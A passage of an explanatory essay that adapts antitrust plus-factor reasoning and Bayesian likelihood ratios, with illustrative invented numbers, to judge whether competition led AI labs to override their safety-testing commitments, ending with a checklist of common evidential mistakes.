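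Consumers and small businesses sued the same three companies again in June 2026, and on 14 November Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) describes how she weighed the clues. All three had moved production into the specialised memory used in AI chips, but each had its own reason to switch because that memory was more profitable. Wise also gave no weight to meetings at trade conferences, and considered the small number of sellers neutral.

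Other allegations impressed her more. All three companies had allegedly decided within the same quarter to stop making DDR4, an older type of memory still in wide use, and had allegedly begun in January 2026 to screen customers with nearly identical questions. The companies blamed booming demand from AI, which is a common cause. Wise replied that the boom had begun years before the questions. But shortages can build slowly, so demand might still explain the questions. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and nobody has proved them.

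The dates alone did not decide either case. This time Samsung cut production last, about four and a half months after the others, and Wise still accepted that the cuts could be parallel.

We can't simply apply the courts' plus factors to AI labs, because courts are looking for an agreement and treat rivalry as an innocent explanation, while we are testing whether rivalry drove the labs' behaviour. The one-month gap that fitted the chip makers' defence would support the claim that a lab was reacting to a competitor. Secret talks would be strong evidence of a cartel, but labs that had secretly agreed to compete less would be under less pressure from each other. Courts look for acts that make no business sense unless rivals do the same, whereas evidence of an override would be an act that the lab's board would have refused if rivals hadn't done it. We can still use the courts' method, but we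 need a new likelihood ratio for each clue.

### Judging clues together without counting them twice

The law professor Christopher Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, argues that judges often fail to weigh clues together. They consider each clue, or plus factor, separately and discard it because it doesn't prove a conspiracy by itself. The Supreme Court's decision in *Continental Ore* (1962) requires judges to look at the evidence as a whole.

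Leslie adds that some clues strengthen each other. Companies may have innocent reasons to check each other's prices or to buy goods from a rival. But a cartel has a use for both, because it has to catch and penalize members who cheat.

Suppose half of cartels check prices and half have such purchases between members, while 10% of honest industries do each (these numbers are invented). Each clue is then 5 times as common among cartels as among honest industries, and if the clues were independent, the pair would be 25 times as common. But if cartels that do one usually do the other, 40% of cartels might do both. If only 1% of honest industries do both, the pair is 40 times as common among cartels.

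The opposite worry is that a lawyer with dozens of plus factors to choose from can find several in almost any industry. Few sellers, similar products and high barriers to new competitors are separate plus factors, but they often occur together in honest markets too. Counting them as three independent clues would exaggerate the case.

Missing clues also matter. *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* (Leslie, 2025) explains that courts do not weigh the plus factors that are absent against those that are present. That may be a sensible legal rule, since cartels hide evidence, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability. In the earlier illustration, a third of cartels and four fifths of competitive markets have unstable shares, so finding unstable shares should multiply the odds of a cartel by about 0.42.

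Both Leslie and the sceptics can be right, because they have different sets of clues in mind. The rule that Kovacic and colleagues give covers both cases. A new clue makes collusion more likely only if, given everything we already know, the clue is still more probable with collusion than without it. For example, catching a company checking prices makes the purchases from rivals more suspicious, but knowing that an industry has only three sellers may make its high barriers to entry less surprising.

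Leslie also complains that because a few companies can move together just by watching each other, judges discount not only their similar conduct but nearly all the other evidence of conspiracy. But a few companies can also conspire more easily than many can, so the most likely conspiracies become the hardest to prove. In the 1990s only Roche and BASF made one type of vitamin A, and according to Kovacic and colleagues even they needed an explicit agreement to raise its price to a monopoly level. Similar conduct is likewise to be expected among the handful of frontier labs and tells us little, but that is no reason to discount a dated memo in which a director objects to a release.

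### Updating the odds

The same arithmetic works for Lab A, the hypothetical lab with an independent trust that cut its testing from eight weeks to four after Lab B had done the same. Suppose the only possible explanations are competitive override and a new testing tool that both labs adopted, and that we start by thinking them equally likely. We have three clues, with invented likelihood ratios.

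- Lab A made its decision two months after Lab B announced its own cut. This is 3 times as likely under override.
- Lab A replaced its old promise of eight weeks with a promise to return to eight weeks if Lab B does. This is 4 times as likely under override.
- Lab A told a newspaper that Lab B had left it no choice. This is 1.5 times as likely under override, because labs often blame their rivals anyway.

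To combine the clues, we multiply the starting odds by each ratio:

1 × 3 × 4 × 1.5 = 18.

The odds are now 18 to 1 in favour of override, which is a probability of 18/19, or about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, but the interview and the wording of the new promise may not be. A lab that wants to blame Lab B in the newspapers will probably word its promise to match. Suppose that, given the timing and the interview, the wording is equally likely under both explanations. Its ratio is then 1 instead of 4, so the odds of override fall to 4.5 to 1 and the probability falls to 82%. Anthropic's revised policy and its executives' interviews about the lost pause pledge are dependent in the same way, since the company produced both to explain the same decision.

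The starting odds matter too. If we had thought that only one such cut in four was an override, we would have started at 1 to 3. The same clues would then give odds of 6 to 1 (86%) if they are independent and 1.5 to 1 (60%) if the promise adds nothing. So two reasonable people could look at the same three clues and reach estimates of 95% and 60%.

These ratios will always be partly guesswork, because nobody has a set of labs with known motives to measure them from. Writing them down is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If one person gives the promise a ratio of 4 and another gives it 1, they can argue about the promise, or look for an early draft of it, instead of arguing about whether competition overrides everything.

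### More than two explanations

The 95% figure depended on a new testing tool being the only alternative explanation. Lab A might also have learned from Lab B's good safety record. Or Lab A's structure might have been inactive while its managers followed Lab B to keep customers. The next table gives an invented probability of seeing each clue under each explanation. We start all four explanations at 25% and assume the clues are independent once we know which explanation is true.

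| Explanation | Timing | New promise | Interview | All three clues | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive override | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 58% |
| Inactive structure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 29% |
| Learning from Lab B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 10% |
| Shared testing tool | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 3% |

To get the final probabilities, we multiply the three numbers in each row and divide each product by the sum of all four, 0.248. Override is still 18 times as likely as the shared tool, but its probability has fallen from 95% to 58%. The timing helps rule out the tool, but it doesn't separate override from learning or from an inactive structure, because Lab A follows Lab B under all three explanations.

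The table also helps decide what to look for next. Another press interview would hardly change the odds. But somebody might find minutes in which the directors say they would have kept eight weeks if Lab B had. If such minutes are ten times as likely under override as under an inactive structure, finding them would raise the odds of override over an inactive structure from 2:1 to 20:1.

Real decisions often have more than one cause, so "some of both" should be on the list too. But a mixture can fit almost any outcome. Suppose universities that use the new tool find it saves two weeks. If the tool were the only cause, we might expect a two-week cut with probability 0.8, and cuts of one, three, four or five weeks with probability 0.05 each. If rivalry may also have contributed, by an unknown amount, we might give each of the five cuts a probability of 0.2.

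A two-week cut would then favour the tool alone by 4 to 1, and a four-week cut would favour the mixture by 4 to 1. Evidence counts against the mixture when the simpler explanation makes a definite prediction that turns out to be right. Even if the evidence favours the mixture, there may be no single answer to how much each cause contributed. In Gan's model of the race, for example, each cause's share of the risk depended on which one was removed first.

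### What five labs can prove

Comparing labs with different structures could provide another clue, but there are very few to compare. Suppose we rank five labs by how long they test a new model, and the two mission-governed labs take the top two places. If structure made no difference, any pair of labs would be equally likely to take those places. There are ten possible pairs, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 10. With seven labs, three of them mission-governed, there are 35 possible groups of three, so the chance of the mission-governed labs taking the top three places would be 1 in 35.

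Researchers commonly want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. A single ranking of five labs can't meet that standard, even if the labs divide perfectly. A ranking of seven can, but only if the researchers predicted in advance that the mission-governed labs would be more careful. If they would have been just as interested to find those labs at the bottom, two of the 35 possible arrangements count, and chance would produce one or the other 5.7% of the time.

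These figures also limit how strong a clue the split can be. Among five labs, its likelihood ratio would be 10 if effective structures always produced a perfect split, and 4 if they did so 40% of the time. Anthropic was the only one of four labs with contracts to refuse the Pentagon's terms. If one of the four had been picked at random to refuse, it would have had a one in four chance of being Anthropic.

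Even if chance doesn't explain the pattern, other differences between the labs might, such as how cautious their founders are. Looking at more decisions by the same labs doesn't solve this. If a founder's caution explains one long test, it probably explains the next nine as well, so ten rankings of five labs provide far less evidence than rankings of 50 different labs.

Finding no difference proves even less. Suppose structure matters, so that mission-governed labs hold back a risky model 70% of the time and conventional labs only 40%, each deciding independently. A perfect split, with both mission-governed labs holding back and all three conventional labs releasing, would occur only about 11% of the time (0.7² × 0.6³). Roughly nine times in ten, there would be no perfect split even though structure matters.

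With the same numbers, all five labs would act alike about 5.1% of the time. If structure had no effect and every lab held back 52% of the time, the same average, all five would act alike about 6.4% of the time. Identical conduct is therefore only 1.25 times as likely in the second case, so seeing it should raise the probability that structure has no effect from 50% to about 56%. A strong common cause would make identical conduct much more frequent in both cases, and could make it even less informative.

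With so few labs, certainty is unlikely, but how sure one needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kovacic and colleagues calculate that requiring 90% certainty for a criminal conviction makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If a government thinks ignoring a real override would be four times as harmful as passing a rule to prevent an imaginary one, it should act once the probability of an override exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

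### A checklist and the commonest mistakes

For any episode in which labs seem to have given way to competition, it helps to work in this order.

1. Describe the act precisely ("cut testing from eight weeks to four"), and find out when the lab decided on it.
2. Check whether anyone at the lab had the power to stop the act and would have used it without rivals. If not, it wasn't an override.
3. List the other explanations, including mixtures, and give each a starting probability.
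4. Write down which clues each explanation predicts before looking for them.
5. Estimate how likely each clue is under each explanation, given the clues already counted. Include clues that should have turned up but didn't.
6. Multiply, then repeat the calculation with less favourable numbers and report the range.
7. Look next for whatever would best separate the two leading explanations.

The most common mistake comes before any of these steps, when people choose only cases in which the labs acted alike. Suppose two labs each face 40 yes-or-no decisions in a year and settle each by coin toss. They will agree on about 20. A critic who published only those 20 would have a long list of parallel conduct, even though the labs had paid no attention to each other. In the new memory-chip case, the buyers included an older type of chip, DDR3, in their claims, although they admitted that Micron had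 kept making it. Wise set that part aside because the conduct wasn't parallel. In a study of AI labs, such a case should stay on the list and count as a difference.

Researchers can fix this by choosing cases based on what prompted the decision rather than what the labs did. They could take every request a government made to several labs in one year, or every model that passed a certain score on a hacking test, and record how each lab responded. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would be on the list whether the labs had accepted or refused it.

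Studying only proven cases causes a similar problem. Kovacic and colleagues point out that we can't tell from records of convicted cartels how strong a clue is, because the records include no honest companies for comparison. The cartels that get caught may also differ from those that don't. Most of what outsiders know about pressure inside AI labs comes from leaks, lawsuits, resignations and the labs' own reports. A lab that publishes a lot, or whose staff talk to journalists, will therefore seem to give way to competition more often than a secretive lab that behaves the same way.

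People also search through many decisions and report the most striking one. If structure made no difference and someone ranked five labs on ten unrelated matters, the chance of at least one perfect split would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Another mistake is counting one source several times. Three newspaper articles that rely on the same unnamed employee are one clue, and multiplying their ratios would wrongly turn a 2 into an 8.
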